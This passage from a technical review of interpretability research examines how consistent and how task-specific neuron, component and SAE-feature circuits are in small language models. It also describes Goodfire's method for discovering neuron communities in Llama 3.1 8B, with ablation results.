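A circuit describes a task as a whole only if the model uses much the same units from one example to the next. Li and Subramani tested this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were adding numbers, evaluating logical expressions, working out which person in a sentence receives something, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering difficult ones.

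For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 100 neurons and four of them are also in the task's circuit, its share is 4%.

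To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 other examples. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task from removing the other five tasks' circuits. These are the median consistency and average specificity for whole components (attention heads and complete MLP blocks) and for single MLP neurons:

| Units | Attribution method | Consistency | Specificity (percentage points) |
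|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Components are therefore consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, while neurons show the opposite pattern. This is partly because components are larger units. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons, so it can be important for every example even if the neurons that matter differ between examples, and it can also serve unrelated tasks.

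A consistency of 4% is far above chance. If each example used a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. The pattern of specificity also held with mean ablation, where the gap was slightly larger.

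The low consistency may partly reflect how many neurons the study counts as important. A set of 10% of a model's neurons contains about 23,000 to 35,000, over a hundred times as many as the agreement circuit. If only a few hundred of them matter much to the task, the rest could vary at random and lower the average. Li and Subramani found low consistency at every size they tried, but the smallest was 1%, or over 2,000 neurons. The tasks also differ in how similar their examples are. A science question about planets presumably requires different knowledge from one about digestion, so it should use some different neurons.

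The circuit also depends on the attribution method. For the same model and task, the neuron circuits from the two methods had an average intersection over union of only 0.16, so a neuron's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it for the task. Methods for ranking the hidden-state dimensions that carry a property disagree in a similar way.

Using SAE features instead of neurons didn't solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, average consistency was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where consistency was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Specificity was almost the same for both. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated 28.3% more of the original accuracy than removing another task's circuit when the units were features, and 29.7% more when they were neurons.

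In the task of identifying who receives something, an average circuit can miss features that matter to the answer. Removing the 256 SAE features shared across the task's examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary by example.

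### Groups of neurons that work together

Instead of starting with a task, researchers can look for neurons that a model repeatedly uses together and work out afterwards what they do. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, from the company Goodfire, does this for Llama 3.1 8B in four steps:

1. **Score.** On each of 10 million prompts, the method multiplies every neuron's activation at the last token by the slope of the top prediction's log probability. It keeps the five neurons with the largest results, ignoring signs, in each of the first 30 layers.
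2. **Connect.** It links two neurons if they appear together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. **Group.** An algorithm divides the resulting network into tightly connected groups, or communities, at six levels of detail. The researchers keep those with up to 128 neurons.
4. **Test.** On new prompts, they check that removing a community changes the prediction, and that keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in some or all of its layers does not.

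The second step is necessary because two frequently used neurons will often be important on the same prompt by chance. If each is important on 1% of 10 million prompts, they should overlap by chance on about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they overlap on 1,300, the excess is more than nine standard deviations, which is enough to link them.

One community helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but with the community removed it predicts "crucial". The researchers tested six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six greatly changed the predictions, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. In another test, the researchers kept the six and removed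 nearly all of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers, leaving in four that are important on a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was only 0.053.

To see how the six work together, the team tried every possible subset on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in these layers still removed:

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
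| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, but the others can replace it, so removing neurons one at a time would have missed the effect. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

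The method found thousands of communities, but they explain the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Here, "explain" means only that the community is enough to replace the other neurons in those layers while the rest of the model runs normally.

Some of this coverage could also be due to chance, because each prompt has many communities and combinations of layers that might pass the tests. In a separate run on 1 million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, while communities with their neurons shuffled covered 2.9%. The difference is large, but because shuffled communities also passed on some prompts, passing on a few prompts is weak evidence for any one community. Neurons selected by activation alone covered about 2.7%, no better than shuffling, which supports Arora and colleagues' objection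 to baselines that use activation to choose neurons.

The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on computations that involve many neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. The method examines only the last token, so it can't find a group that reads a number at one position and adds it at another. It also leaves out the last two layers, where even single predictions seemed to depend on many neurons. Most of the communities it found have modest roles. According to labels from a language model, 42.3% complete common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% suppress particular words, while only 3.7% retrieve facts, copy information or calculate.

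The idea that neurons work in groups also appears in the translation research. In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues chose their classifier's penalties partly to keep groups of neurons in the ranking. In the LSTM language model, Lakretz and colleagues had to remove ten units together before accuracy on simple sentences fell. Both studies started with a grammatical property and looked for neurons related to it. The community method starts with neurons that affect the same predictions, and one of the groups it found suppresses the word "fraction".

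The communities resemble the grammatical groups in some respects. For example, one community detects the plural ending "-s", and without that community the model continues as if the word were singular. But in Dalvi and colleagues' study, a neuron could belong to several groups, and some belonged to the groups for different forms of adjectives. The community method assigns each neuron to only one group at each level of detail, so it could separate neurons that work together or place a shared neuron in only one of its groups.
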